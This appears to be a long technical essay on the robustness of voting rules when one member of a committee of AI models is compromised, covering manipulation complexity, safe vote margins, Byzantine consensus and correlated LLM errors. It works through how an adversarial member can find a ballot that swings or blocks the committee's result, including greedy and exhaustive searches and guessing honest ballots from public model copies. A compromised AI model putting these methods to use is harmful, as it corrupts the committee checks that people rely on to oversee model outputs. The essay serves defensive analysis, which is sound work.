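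These results assume that the other members vote at random, which honest models usually don't, so they don't show that a committee of models should replace majority rule with something like tribes. The next table compares the two rules in a committee of 15 with one compromised member. The tribes rule uses five groups of three, which makes it almost balanced, returning "yes" 48.7% of the time when votes are random.

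| | Majority | Tribes, right answer "yes" | Tribes, right answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, honest members guessing | 20.9% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Pivotal, honest members 90% accurate | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Error rate, compromised member always wrong | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The compromised member has less power under tribes than under majority rule when the honest members guess, but far more when they are 90% accurate. At that accuracy, the committee also makes many more mistakes under tribes. The compromised member can get a false "yes" under tribes if the two others in its group are wrong, while under majority rule it needs seven of the 14 honest members to be wrong.

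## How hard is it to find the ballot that works?

A voting rule that lets one voter change the result might still make the right ballot too hard to find. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed this difficulty as a practical way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. They compared voting with cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for authorised users and very difficult for everyone else. Counting the votes should likewise be quick, but a voter who knows every other ballot should need an impractical amount of time to work out how to exploit them.

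Under plurality, the adversary only has to vote for the option it wants. The right ranked ballot is less obvious, because the order of the lower places can decide the result.

### Building the ballot from the top down

Bartholdi and colleagues first showed that many familiar rules give no such protection. Their "greedy" procedure puts the adversary's option first on the ballot. It then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without beating the adversary's option. If no remaining option can go in the next place, the procedure ends with the result that the adversary's option can't win.

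Suppose a committee of five uses the Borda count with four options, so that a ballot gives three points, two, one and none. Ties go to the earliest letter, and the honest members vote as follows:

- A > B > C > D
- A > B > D > C
- B > A > C > D
- C > A > B > D

A has 10 points, B has 8, C has 5 and D has 1. The adversary wants B to win, so the procedure puts B first, which raises it to 11. In second place A would reach 12 and win, but C would reach only 7, so C goes there. In third place A would reach 11 and win the tie, so D goes there. A goes last and stays at 10. The finished ballot is B > C > D > A, and B wins by 11 points to 10. If the adversary wants C to win, the procedure fails at third place, because C has only 8 points and either A or B would be ahead of it.

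If the procedure gets stuck, no other ballot would have worked. Being stuck means that every unplaced option would beat the adversary's option if put in the next free place. On any complete ballot, one of these unplaced options ranks above the others, and it scores at least as well there as it would have in that free place. It therefore beats the adversary's option on that ballot.

This argument works for any rule that elects the option with the highest score, as long as ranking an option above more of the others never lowers its score. Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland's rule all qualify. Maximin scores an option by its votes in its worst one-to-one contest, and Copeland's rule scores it by the number of one-to-one contests it wins minus the number it loses. With ten options, the procedure needs at most 45 checks, although there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

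### A tiebreak from chess

Copeland's rule often produces ties. Chess federations have long settled similar ties with a second-order score, which makes the winner the tied player whose beaten opponents have the highest total score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that adding this tiebreak makes Copeland's rule NP-hard to manipulate. In the worst cases, every known method for solving an NP-hard problem takes time that grows explosively with the problem's size.

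The second-order score makes distant parts of the ballot affect each other. Suppose A and B tie, A has beaten D, and the adversary wants B to win. If the compromised member ranks D above F and this makes D win that contest, D's score rises, and so does A's tiebreak score. The greedy procedure fails because the right choice for one place on the ballot now depends on what goes in the others.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which lists three conditions and needs at least one to hold. Each true-or-false value becomes a pair of options that the honest voters have left tied, so the manipulator decides which one wins by ranking it above the other. Each clause becomes a rival of the adversary's option. The rival is three tiebreak points behind and has beaten three of the paired options, so it catches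 up only if all three win their pairs. To keep every rival behind, the manipulator must make at least one of the three options each rival has beaten lose its pair, which is the same as solving the puzzle. With 30 pairs, the manipulator has more than a billion possible combinations of winners.

Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that the single transferable vote is NP-hard to manipulate, even when it elects only one winner, which makes it the same as instant run-off. Conitzer and Walsh explain that this result doesn't depend on the tiebreaking rule, because a proof can use elections that never produce a tie.

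### How the tiebreak changes the difficulty

The chess result raised the question of which other tiebreaks make an easy rule hard. The table gives the answers for three voting rules. "Easy" means a fast procedure always finds the best ballot, and "hard" means NP-hard.

| Tiebreak | Plurality | Borda | Instant run-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Uniform random draw | Easy | Easy | Hard |
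| Randomly chosen ballot | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Custom rule that looks only at which options tie | Easy | Can be hard | Hard |

*Ties Matter*, by Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon, shows that the greedy procedure works with any fixed tie-breaking order. It only has to keep rivals that would win a tie strictly behind, as it did with A in the Borda example. For ties broken by a uniform random draw, the paper gives a different procedure that covers every rule that gives points by rank. This procedure starts with the ballot that gives the most points to the weakest options, which keeps the winning score as low as possible. It then checks whether making one option win outright, or adding good options to the tie, would improve the adversary's expected result.

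They also proved that a custom tiebreak can make Borda, maximin and Copeland hard to manipulate, even if it depends only on which options have tied. Plurality stays easy to manipulate under such tiebreaks, but can become hard if the tiebreak can also depend on the ballots.

The difficulty also depends on the adversary's aim. With a uniform draw, maximin is easy to manipulate for an adversary that wants one particular option and dislikes all the others equally. In *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, Obraztsova and Elkind proved that maximin is hard to manipulate for an adversary that wants anything except one particular option. In their proof, the unwanted option is always among the winners, so the adversary has to make as many other options as possible tie with it to reduce its chance in the draw. A compromised member that would accept any wrong answer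 has this second aim. Copeland's rule is also hard to manipulate under a uniform draw, while Bucklin and the top-two run-off are easy.

*Ties Matter* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2013), a different paper with the same main title, studies ties settled by a randomly chosen ballot. This tiebreak makes it hard to find a ballot that works under either Borda or Bucklin, because the adversary has to decide which rivals to let into the tie, and each ballot that the program might draw may rank those rivals differently. The Schulze method, which Debian and Wikimedia use for votes, includes this tiebreak.

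*How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh, 2013) examines the separate problem faced by a chair who settles ties. If ties arise only at the end of the count, the chair can elect any of the tied options without computing anything. Under instant run-off, ties can arise in every round, and it is NP-hard to work out which choices lead to the desired winner. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, is hard for a voter to manipulate but easy for a chair, because the chair settles ties only in the final round.

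### Trying every ballot

This hardness doesn't protect a small committee, because it appears only as the number of options grows. Three options give six rankings, four give 24 and five give 120. An adversary that knows the honest ballots can run the count once for each ranking and keep the one with the result it likes best. In the Borda example, two of the 24 ballots elect B and the other 22 elect A, so trying them all gives the complete option set.

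This method works for every rule and tiebreak in the table. If the tiebreak is random, the program calculates each option's chance of winning instead of recording a single winner. A compromised chair can use the same method, since an instant run-off with four options has at most 24 elimination orders.

Bartholdi and colleagues made the same point in 1989. They also accepted that their theorem concerns worst cases, that real elections might be small enough for exhaustive search, and that good shortcuts might exist. Researchers later found such shortcuts. Conitzer and Walsh describe an algorithm for instant run-off whose worst-case running time grows by a factor of only about 1.62 with each extra option. In experiments, the algorithm often found a winning ballot quickly, even with hundreds of options.

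The search could be harder if the adversary doesn't know how the other members will vote. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang proved that this uncertainty can make some voting rules hard for even a single voter to manipulate, even with few options. But a committee of five is still small enough to search. With four options, the four honest members can submit 331,776 combinations of rankings. Testing each of the compromised member's 24 possible ballots against every combination takes about eight million counts, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes. The adversary then weights each result by how likely it thinks that combination is.

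### Testing language models as strategic voters

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests language models on strategic voting in 600 generated elections, each with five voters and three to five options. Each prompt gives the model its true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tiebreak order. To mark the model's vote, a program tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options, and records which ones would have given the model a better result than honest voting.

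In half of the elections, lying can get the voter a better winner. In the other half it can't, so the benchmark also detects models that lie when it doesn't help them. The prompts come in four versions. One asks for an honest vote, one asks the model to get the best winner it can, one stresses the civic value of honesty, and one tells the model it is an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports only baselines, with no results from language models. In elections where a dishonest ballot can improve the result, exhaustive search always finds one and honest voting, by definition, never does. A random ballot improves the result in 22% of these elections, with a rate of 30% under instant run-off and 13% under Borda. Instant run-off is the rule with the hardness theorem, but in these small elections it is easier than Borda to exploit by luck.

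Results from models would show whether a supposedly honest member might vote strategically without any attack. They would show less about a compromised member, because an adversary can use a short program to find the best ballot instead of relying on a model's reasoning.

### Voting with limited information

An adversary may know something about the other votes without knowing each ballot. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tests how much such partial knowledge helps. The researchers trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose a ballot in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options. Each network received its own preferences and one summary of the election, such as how many voters ranked each option first or which option wins each one-to-one contest. The researchers then measured how much better the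 networks did on average than if they had voted honestly.

Borda was easy to exploit, and even fairly small networks learned to do it. The networks had little success against instant run-off, although a voter with full information could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. Minimax (another name for maximin) and Split Cycle, a newer rule based on one-to-one contests, were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall.

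How much the networks gained depended heavily on the kind of information they had. In two of the three ways of generating elections, the larger networks could benefit from manipulation under all eight rules by knowing only which option wins each one-to-one contest. With six options, knowing the first-place counts helped little except under plurality. The networks also learned to exploit Nanson's rule, which is NP-hard to manipulate, so a proof of hardness did not guarantee that a rule was safe in elections of this size.

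These results give some reason to keep honest ballots secret until the count, especially under instant run-off. But secrecy may not hide much in a committee of AI models. If the honest members are publicly available, the adversary can ask its own copies of them the same question and guess their ballots much more precisely than the networks could.

### Which rules are least manipulable?

Comparisons of voting rules lead to conflicting recommendations because they measure different things. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) studies groups of voters who coordinate to misreport their preferences. In its model, each voter adopts one shared ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. As the number of voters grows, a coalition can almost always change a plurality result if θ is below (m − 2)/(3m − 2), where m is the number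 of options, and almost never if θ is above it. With four options, this threshold is 20% for plurality, about 6% for a top-two run-off, and zero for instant run-off. The model also ranked the rules accurately by vulnerability on real data from Netflix ratings and ranked elections.

Those thresholds apply to very large electorates and are of little use for a committee of five. With three options, a θ of 85% makes each member's first choice right 90% of the time, as in the running example. This θ is far above the plurality threshold of 14%, so a large electorate would almost never be open to manipulation. But in the committee of five, the honest vote is close enough for one ballot to matter on about 5% of questions.

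Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, use a measure that does apply to small groups. They count how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would always serve that voter at least as well as its best lie. In a committee of five, the number is two under plurality and at most four under instant run-off. Under Borda it is the number of options minus two, so one copy is enough when there are three options. They also prove that no rule that treats voters alike and allows every option to win can guarantee a lower number than Borda's for electorates of every size.

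By this measure, Borda is the best of the three rules for a committee of five with three options, although Holliday and colleagues found it among the easiest to exploit. The measure counts only what a voter gains by lying. In the earlier example where one Borda ballot overturned a three-to-one honest majority, the compromised member voted B > C > A. If that ranking is the adversary's true preference, the ballot is honest and the measure counts no manipulation.

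## How large a lead is safe against one bad vote?

A developer can't tell a compromised ballot from an honest one, but a single ballot can change the gap between two options only slightly. If the lead is large enough, the developer can trust the result without knowing which member is compromised. Xu and colleagues worked out how large the lead must be to guarantee that the winner is the honest members' plurality choice when up to t members are faulty.

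| Guarantee | Up to t faulty members | One compromised member |
|---|---|---|
| The honest plurality wins a plurality vote | Honest lead above t | Honest lead of at least 2 |
| The tally proves that the winner is the honest plurality | Observed lead above t | Observed lead of at least 2 |
| The tally is certain to contain that proof | Honest lead above 2t | Honest lead of at least 3 |

### Why these leads are needed

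Suppose A leads the runner-up, B, by more than t honest votes. The faulty members can add at most t votes to B, so A still finishes ahead. The other options have no more honest votes than B, so they can't catch up either.

If t members are faulty, a lead of t among the honest votes is too small. In Xu and colleagues' proof, A has the honest lead and all t faulty members vote for B, which brings B level with A, or past it if the lead was smaller than t. The proof assumes that an honest participant never declares A the winner after seeing at least as many votes for B. A tiebreak that favours A would give the right result after an exact tie, but it would give the wrong one if B had the honest lead of t and the faulty members voted for A.

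For example, suppose a committee of four votes A, A, B, B. The honest members preferred A by two to one if the compromised member voted for B, and B by two to one if it voted for A. The ballots are the same either way, so no rule can always pick the honest plurality.

Several faulty members can create a false lead that looks safe. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, seven honest participants split 3–2–1–1, and three faulty ones all vote for the runner-up, which then wins by five votes to three.

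The program can measure only the observed lead. If A's observed lead is above t, A would still be ahead without its faulty votes, because there are at most t of them. If the observed lead is exactly t, the honest members may be tied, with t faulty members all voting for A. Xu and colleagues assume that the members have agreed in advance how to settle honest ties, and the agreed rule may favour B. A protocol that never returns a wrong plurality must therefore give no answer when the observed lead is t or less.

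This conclusion depends on how the committee treats a tie among the honest members. A three-two vote for A shows that at least as many honest members chose A as B, which is enough if either answer is acceptable after such a tie. The stricter test is for a committee that wants more honest votes for its answer than against it.

For the last threshold, suppose the honest lead is L. If the t faulty members all vote for B, the observed lead falls to L − t, which is above t only if L is above 2t. With one compromised member and an honest lead of exactly two, a plurality vote still returns the honest members' top choice, but the compromised member can stop the stricter protocol from answering by cutting the observed lead to one.

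Xu and colleagues also write the condition for a safe plurality vote in terms of the total number of members, N. If B honest members choose the runner-up and C choose other options, the honest lead is above t when

N > 2t + 2B + C.

An honest vote for the runner-up therefore reduces the safety margin twice as much as an honest vote for a third option. The paper suggests that a participant undecided between two options could vote for a third, but that would be bad advice for a committee of models, because the member would be hiding its best judgement to make the count look clearer.

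### Small committees

A rule is strict if it answers only when the observed lead is at least two votes. The next table shows how such a rule works on yes-or-no questions when one member is compromised.

| Members | Closest vote that gives an answer | Closest honest split that guarantees an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | None |
| 4 | 3–1 | 3–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 4–0 |
| 6 | 4–2 | 4–1 |
| 7 | 5–2 | 5–1 |

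A committee of three must be unanimous, because a two-one vote has a lead of only one. The compromised member can therefore block any answer by disagreeing with the other two. A committee of five needs at least a four-one vote, which protects its answers but still lets the compromised member block an answer to about a third of the questions in the running example.

Even-sized committees do relatively well here because they can reach a lead of exactly two on a yes-or-no question. In an odd committee, the lead is always an odd number, so the smallest lead above one is three. Adding a fifth member to a committee of four therefore raises the number of votes needed for a lead above one from three to four.

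With more than two options, a committee of five doesn't always need four matching votes. A 3–1–1 vote passes because its lead is two, but a 2–1–1–1 vote fails because its lead is only one.

The program can sometimes stop before every member has voted. Xu and colleagues count all the missing votes as going to the runner-up and check whether the lead would still be large enough. In their example of ten participants under ordinary plurality, seven votes are enough to settle the result. In a committee of five with a strict rule, the program can skip the last model if the first four agree.

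### Changing a vote or removing one

A compromised vote has two different effects on the lead, depending on whether one imagines removing it or changing it.

| Change to the ballots | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| A vote for A switches to B | Falls by 2 |
| A vote for A disappears or switches to C | Falls by 1 |
| A vote for C switches to B | Falls by 1 |
| B gains a new vote | Falls by 1 |

A switch from A to B cuts A's lead over B by two votes, because A loses a vote and B gains one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) bases the certificate for its data-poisoning defence on this. In that defence, adding or removing one training example changes at most one classifier's vote.

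Suppose option c wins with n(c) votes. For each rival r, let e(r) be 1 if r would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise. The result is certain to survive up to ρ changed votes, where

ρ = ⌊(n(c) − max[n(r) + e(r)]) / 2⌋.

The maximum is over all rivals, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The formula works because if ρ votes change, c loses at most ρ votes and each rival gains at most ρ, so each gap shrinks by at most 2ρ. The formula ensures that every gap is at least 2ρ after setting aside one vote for any rival that would win a tie.

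In a committee of five that votes 3–1–1 for A, the lead is two. The worst single switch makes the vote 2–2–1, so ρ is 1 if ties favour A and 0 if they favour B. Levine and Feizi note that a fixed tiebreak can raise the certificate by up to one. A 4–1 vote has a lead of three and survives one changed vote under any tiebreak. Ghitu and Wicker use a simpler condition that ignores the tiebreak and requires a lead of at least 2k + 1 to withstand k changes.

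The 3–1–1 vote passes the strict rule even when one changed vote could have overturned it, because the rule establishes only which option the honest members preferred. That check removes the compromised vote, which moves the lead by one. Levine and Feizi's certificate establishes whether the compromised member could have produced a different result, so it has to allow for a changed vote, which can move the lead by two. If the compromised member was one of the three that voted for A, the honest members split 2–1–1 and A was the honest plurality. But the compromised member could still have elected B by switching its vote to B, if ties favour B.

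The number of votes an adversary must change also depends on the result it wants. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the number by repeatedly moving votes from the leading options to the adversary's target. After a 3–2 vote for A over B, one switch is enough to elect B. Electing C, which has no votes, takes three switches, or two if C wins ties.

Levine and Feizi's ensembles had far more members than most committees of models. For at least half of the test images, the result was guaranteed to stay the same after adding or removing more than 500 training images for handwritten digits, 20 for traffic signs and nine for small photographs. Even a unanimous committee of five can withstand at most two changed votes.

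Such guarantees can also improve without a larger committee. The certificate assumes that one bad training example gives the adversary full control of a classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that when the individual classifiers are hard to mislead with false labels, a small ensemble can have stronger guarantees than a very large one.

### Returning some honest member's answer

A committee could accept a weaker guarantee than always returning the honest plurality. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) required only that the result be some honest participant's input, a problem now known as strong consensus. With m options and up to t faulty members, a committee needs more than mt members to always return such a result.

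To see why, suppose there are exactly mt members and each of the m options gets t votes. Whichever option wins, its supporters may be the t faulty members. With one more member, some option must get more than t votes, and at least one of those votes comes from an honest member. A central program can return that option.

With one compromised member, the committee therefore needs more members than options. Three members can't meet the standard with three options, because they may give three different answers. Five members can meet it with up to four options. If models write their own answers, the number of options has no limit, so no committee is large enough. *Quick Order Fairness* (Cachin, Mićić and colleagues, 2021) considers strong consensus unsuitable for practical use because the number of members it requires depends on the number of options.

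That judgement is too harsh for a committee that may sometimes give no answer. Such a committee can require two matching votes, and at least one of them will be honest because only one member is compromised. It then fails to answer only if all five votes differ, which is very rare in the running example.

Strong consensus is harder to achieve when the members must agree by exchanging messages. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) reports that the only earlier protocol that worked with the smallest possible number of participants needed exponential computation and communication. The paper presents efficient protocols. A program that collects all the ballots doesn't have this difficulty.

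Random choice can make an honest answer likely, but not certain. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, studied networks in which messages may take any length of time to arrive. They proved that no protocol for n participants can guarantee an honest input with a probability above

1 − f/(n − t),

where f is the actual number of faulty participants and t is the largest number the protocol must tolerate. They also found a protocol that reaches this limit. For five members with one compromised, the limit is 75%. A central program that waits for all five ballots can do slightly better. If all the answers differ, it can draw one at random and return an honest member's answer 80% of the time. A protocol in Goren and colleagues' setting can't wait for a fifth ballot that may never arrive, and one of the other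 four may be the compromised one.

### Coming close to the honest plurality

Strong consensus does not depend on how many honest members chose the winner. Fitzi and Garay's *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols For Strong And Differential Consensus* (2003) adds this requirement with δ-differential consensus, in which the winner may trail any other option by at most δ honest votes. If δ is 0, the winner must have the most honest votes or tie for the most, and if δ is 1, it may be one honest vote behind.

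Xu and colleagues report that no rule can guarantee a δ below t. For example, if one member of the committee of four that voted A, A, B, B is compromised, whichever option wins may be one honest vote behind the other, so no rule can guarantee a δ of 0.

A plurality vote with a central count achieves the best possible value, δ = t. The winner has at least as many votes as any other option, and at most t of the winner's votes are faulty, so it trails any other option by at most t honest votes.

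Cachin and colleagues explain that in networks with unlimited delays, the smallest possible δ is twice the number of faulty members, because the protocol has to allow for as many late honest votes as faulty ones. They study the order in which blockchains process payments and trades, where a dishonest participant can profit by placing its own trade just before someone else's. An earlier definition of fair order used the share of participants that had received one message before another. They replaced that share with a difference in numbers, because the limits on what a protocol can guarantee depend on that difference.

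If a committee of models has one compromised member, a lead of two votes is enough to show that the winning answer also has the most votes among the honest members, whatever the committee's size. A 26–24 vote is therefore safe with only 52% of the votes, while a 3–2 vote is unsafe even with 60% because the lead is only one.

### Numerical answers

The honest plurality may be the wrong standard when members give numbers, because two good estimates can differ slightly. *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025) lists two alternatives. One requires the result to lie between the smallest and largest honest inputs, and the other requires it to be close to the honest median.

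A committee of five can meet both standards by returning the median of all five numbers. Suppose the honest members answer 10, 12, 13 and 20. If the compromised member answers 12 or lower, the median is 12, and if it answers 13 or higher, the median is 13. If it answers with a number between 12 and 13, that number is the median, so it can choose the result only within that range.

### Ranked ballots

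Melnyk and colleagues extended the theory to members that rank the options and must produce a single ranking. Their basic requirement, Pareto-validity, applies honest unanimity to every pair of options, so if all honest members rank one option above another, the result must too.

A central program could try to meet this requirement by keeping every pair on which at least n − t ballots agree. In a committee of five with one compromised member, that means four ballots. But these pairs may form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking can satisfy.

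With five members and three options, this can't happen. Every ballot disagrees with at least one of the three pairs in the cycle, so there are at least five disagreements in total. But if at least four ballots support each pair, there are at most three.

If one of three members is compromised, no rule can guarantee Pareto-validity. Suppose the ballots are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any ranking reverses at least one of these preferences, and the two members who share it may be the honest ones.

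Melnyk and colleagues state that their protocol achieves Pareto-validity with any number of options if fewer than a third of the members are faulty. However, their proof rules out only cycles of three options, and the claim fails when there are more. A committee of five could cast these ballots:

- A > B > C > D > E
- B > C > D > E > A
- C > D > E > A > B
- D > E > A > B > C
- E > A > B > C > D

Four of the five members rank A above B, and four support each of the orders B above C, C above D, D above E, and E above A. Any ranking must reverse at least one of these orders. The only member that prefers the reversed order may be the compromised one, in which case the ranking contradicts all four honest members.

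Counting disagreements gives the correct condition for a central count. A cycle of m options contains m pairs, and at most t ballots disagree with each pair. Every ballot disagrees with at least one pair, so a cycle is impossible with more than mt members. This is also the condition for strong consensus. With t = 1, five members can guarantee Pareto-validity for up to four options.

### How close can the result come to the Kemeny ranking?

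Pareto-validity imposes no requirement when the honest members disagree, so Melnyk and colleagues also consider the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest disagreements with the honest ballots. Each pair of options that a ballot orders the opposite way counts as one disagreement.

They prove that no deterministic protocol can always find this ranking. The number of disagreements may have to be as much as

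n / (n − 2t)

times the minimum. With four members and one compromised, this factor is 2. If the ballots are A > B, A > B, B > A and B > A, the honest members may prefer A by two to one. A result that puts B first then disagrees with two honest members, while the Kemeny ranking disagrees with only one. The factor falls to 1.25 for ten members with one compromised, and approaches 3 when nearly a third of the members are faulty.

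A program with all the ballots can stay within this limit by choosing the ranking that has the fewest total disagreements with them, counting the compromised ballot. Let x be the number of disagreements between the chosen ranking and the honest ballots, y the number between the honest Kemeny ranking and those same ballots, and d the number of pairs on which the two rankings differ.

1. Each faulty ballot can favour the chosen ranking by at most d disagreements, so x ≤ y + td.
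2. On each of the d pairs, every honest ballot disagrees with one ranking or the other, so (n − t)d ≤ x + y.
3. Combining the two gives x ≤ y × n/(n − 2t).

For a committee of five with one compromised member, the result therefore has at most five-thirds as many disagreements as the best possible ranking.

### Members that exchange votes among themselves

According to Tseng's *Voting in the presence of byzantine faults*, many safety-critical systems rely on a correct central count, but one isn't always feasible. Without it, members may have to send their votes to each other, and a faulty member can tell one "yes" and another "no".

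Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in 1980 that agreement under these conditions requires more than 3t members when t are faulty. A committee of three therefore can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose X honestly votes "yes", Z honestly votes "no", and Y is faulty. Y acts like an honest "yes" voter towards X and like an honest "no" voter towards Z.

Even if X and Z compare messages, X can't tell whether Y sent conflicting votes or Y is honest and Z is misreporting what Y sent. In the second case, X and Y would both be honest and have voted "yes", so X has to accept "yes". By the same reasoning, Z has to accept "no", so X and Z end up with different results even though both are honest.

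A committee of four can tolerate one faulty member. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) describes a standard method. Members send their votes through a protocol that gives all honest members the same list, and each then picks the most frequent answer on it. The faulty member still has a vote, so the honest lead matters just as it does with a central count. To tolerate t faulty members, Xu and colleagues' basic protocol needs more than 3t members and an honest lead above t.

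Digital signatures lower the required number of members, because they let members prove who sent a message. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) gives a protocol that uses them to tolerate any number of faulty members below half. It can't tolerate half, because if half the members vote 0 and the faulty half act like honest members voting 1, nobody can tell which half is honest. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves the same limit by comparing two equal groups with opposite votes. Xu and colleagues also avoid the 3t requirement when every message reaches all members in the same form, as in a radio broadcast. A central count has the same advantage.

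Some groups of language models work without a central count. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), agents send answers only to their neighbours in a network, and an adversarial agent may send different answers to different neighbours. Each honest agent scores the answers it receives, rather than trusting the senders' reported confidence, and discards some of those that score lower than its own.

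In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents proposed numbers to each other until at least two-thirds voted to stop. A valid result had to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers, as in strong consensus. Adversarial agents couldn't send conflicting messages, but adding even one to a group of eight honest agents sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number, so the adversaries mainly blocked a result, as a compromised member can under a strict rule.

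## What happens when the voters are language models?

If the four honest members in the running example err independently, they split two to two on 4.9% of yes-or-no questions. Real models make many of the same mistakes, which changes how often they split and on which questions. In many systems, the models also read each other's answers before the final vote, so a compromised member can influence the other members' votes as well as cast its own.

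### How often honest models split

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) counted ties in panels of model judges on four datasets. In two, MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

| Judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | CC-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
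| 4 | 12.4% | 7.3% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 6.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The row for four judges corresponds to the four honest members of the running example. A compromised fifth member could break all of these ties, so it would decide 2.1% of the items in AlphaNLI and at least 12.4% in MNLI. The MNLI figure is a minimum because MNLI has three labels, so four judges can also split two-one-one, and a fifth vote can then create a tie.

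Panels of five tied on at most 1.1% of items, which makes them look much safer in the table than they are. They rarely tied because when the other four votes were evenly split, the fifth nearly always broke the tie. A developer who checks only how often the whole panel ties will miss most of the cases in which one vote decided the result.

Close votes are a better guide. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), five language-model classifiers judged whether arguments were logically valid, and they split three to two on 76 of 960 arguments (7.9%). In each of these close votes, any one of the three classifiers in the majority could have reversed the result by switching. On average, a classifier was in the majority in three-fifths of the close votes, so the other four split evenly on 4.75% of all the arguments, almost exactly the rate in the running example.

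An adversary would gain more power by compromising some members of that committee than others. The classifier Scout was on the losing side in 41 of the 76 close votes, so the other four members split evenly on only the remaining 35 arguments, or 3.6% of all arguments. Maverick+FS was on the losing side in only 22, so the other four split evenly on 54 arguments, or 5.6%. Compromising Maverick+FS instead of Scout would therefore give an adversary about 50% more power.

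Ties also occur when one model votes many times. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 1,837 questions about videos and found ties on 49 of them, or 2.7%. The program broke each tie by picking the option that had appeared first. An alphabetical tiebreak would have picked a different option on 26 of the 49.

### Shared errors

Researchers measure how far two models fail on the same questions by their error correlation. It is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. The average over all pairs of judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 0.39 on MNLI. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent judges with a formula from survey statistics:

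n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and four honest members with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8. The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members had the same accuracy but erred independently.

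Mixing models from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Newer models show much the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine makers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems.

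*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

Forecasting errors can be even more strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 questions about the chances of future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If a committee returns the median estimate, a compromised member can't push it outside the range of the honest members' estimates, but those estimates may all be too high or all too low.

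Shared errors also make tiebreaks less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

The earlier comparison of tiebreaks assumed that two honest members never give the same wrong answer. If two wrong members instead agree 87% of the time, most splits are two-two rather than two-one-one, and the compromised member wins those outright by three votes to two. In the running example, this raises the rate of wrong answers from 2.8% to 4.9% with a random tiebreak, and from 0.4% to 4.6% if the committee refuses to answer ties.

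### Easy and hard questions

Members' errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder for everybody. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and each honest member gets them right 97.5% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and each honest member gets them right only 60% of the time. Each honest member's overall accuracy is still 90%, and within each group of questions they err independently.

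Four honest members then split evenly on 0.4% of the easy questions and 34.6% of the hard ones. Over all questions they split evenly 7.2% of the time, and 96% of these splits are on hard questions. A compromised member can therefore decide the vote almost only on hard questions, where the honest members are least reliable.

Misleading questions have the opposite effect on the number of splits. Suppose 10% of questions are misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time on those and 97.8% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is again 90%, but the members usually agree on the wrong answer to the misleading questions. The next table compares the three cases for a committee of five.

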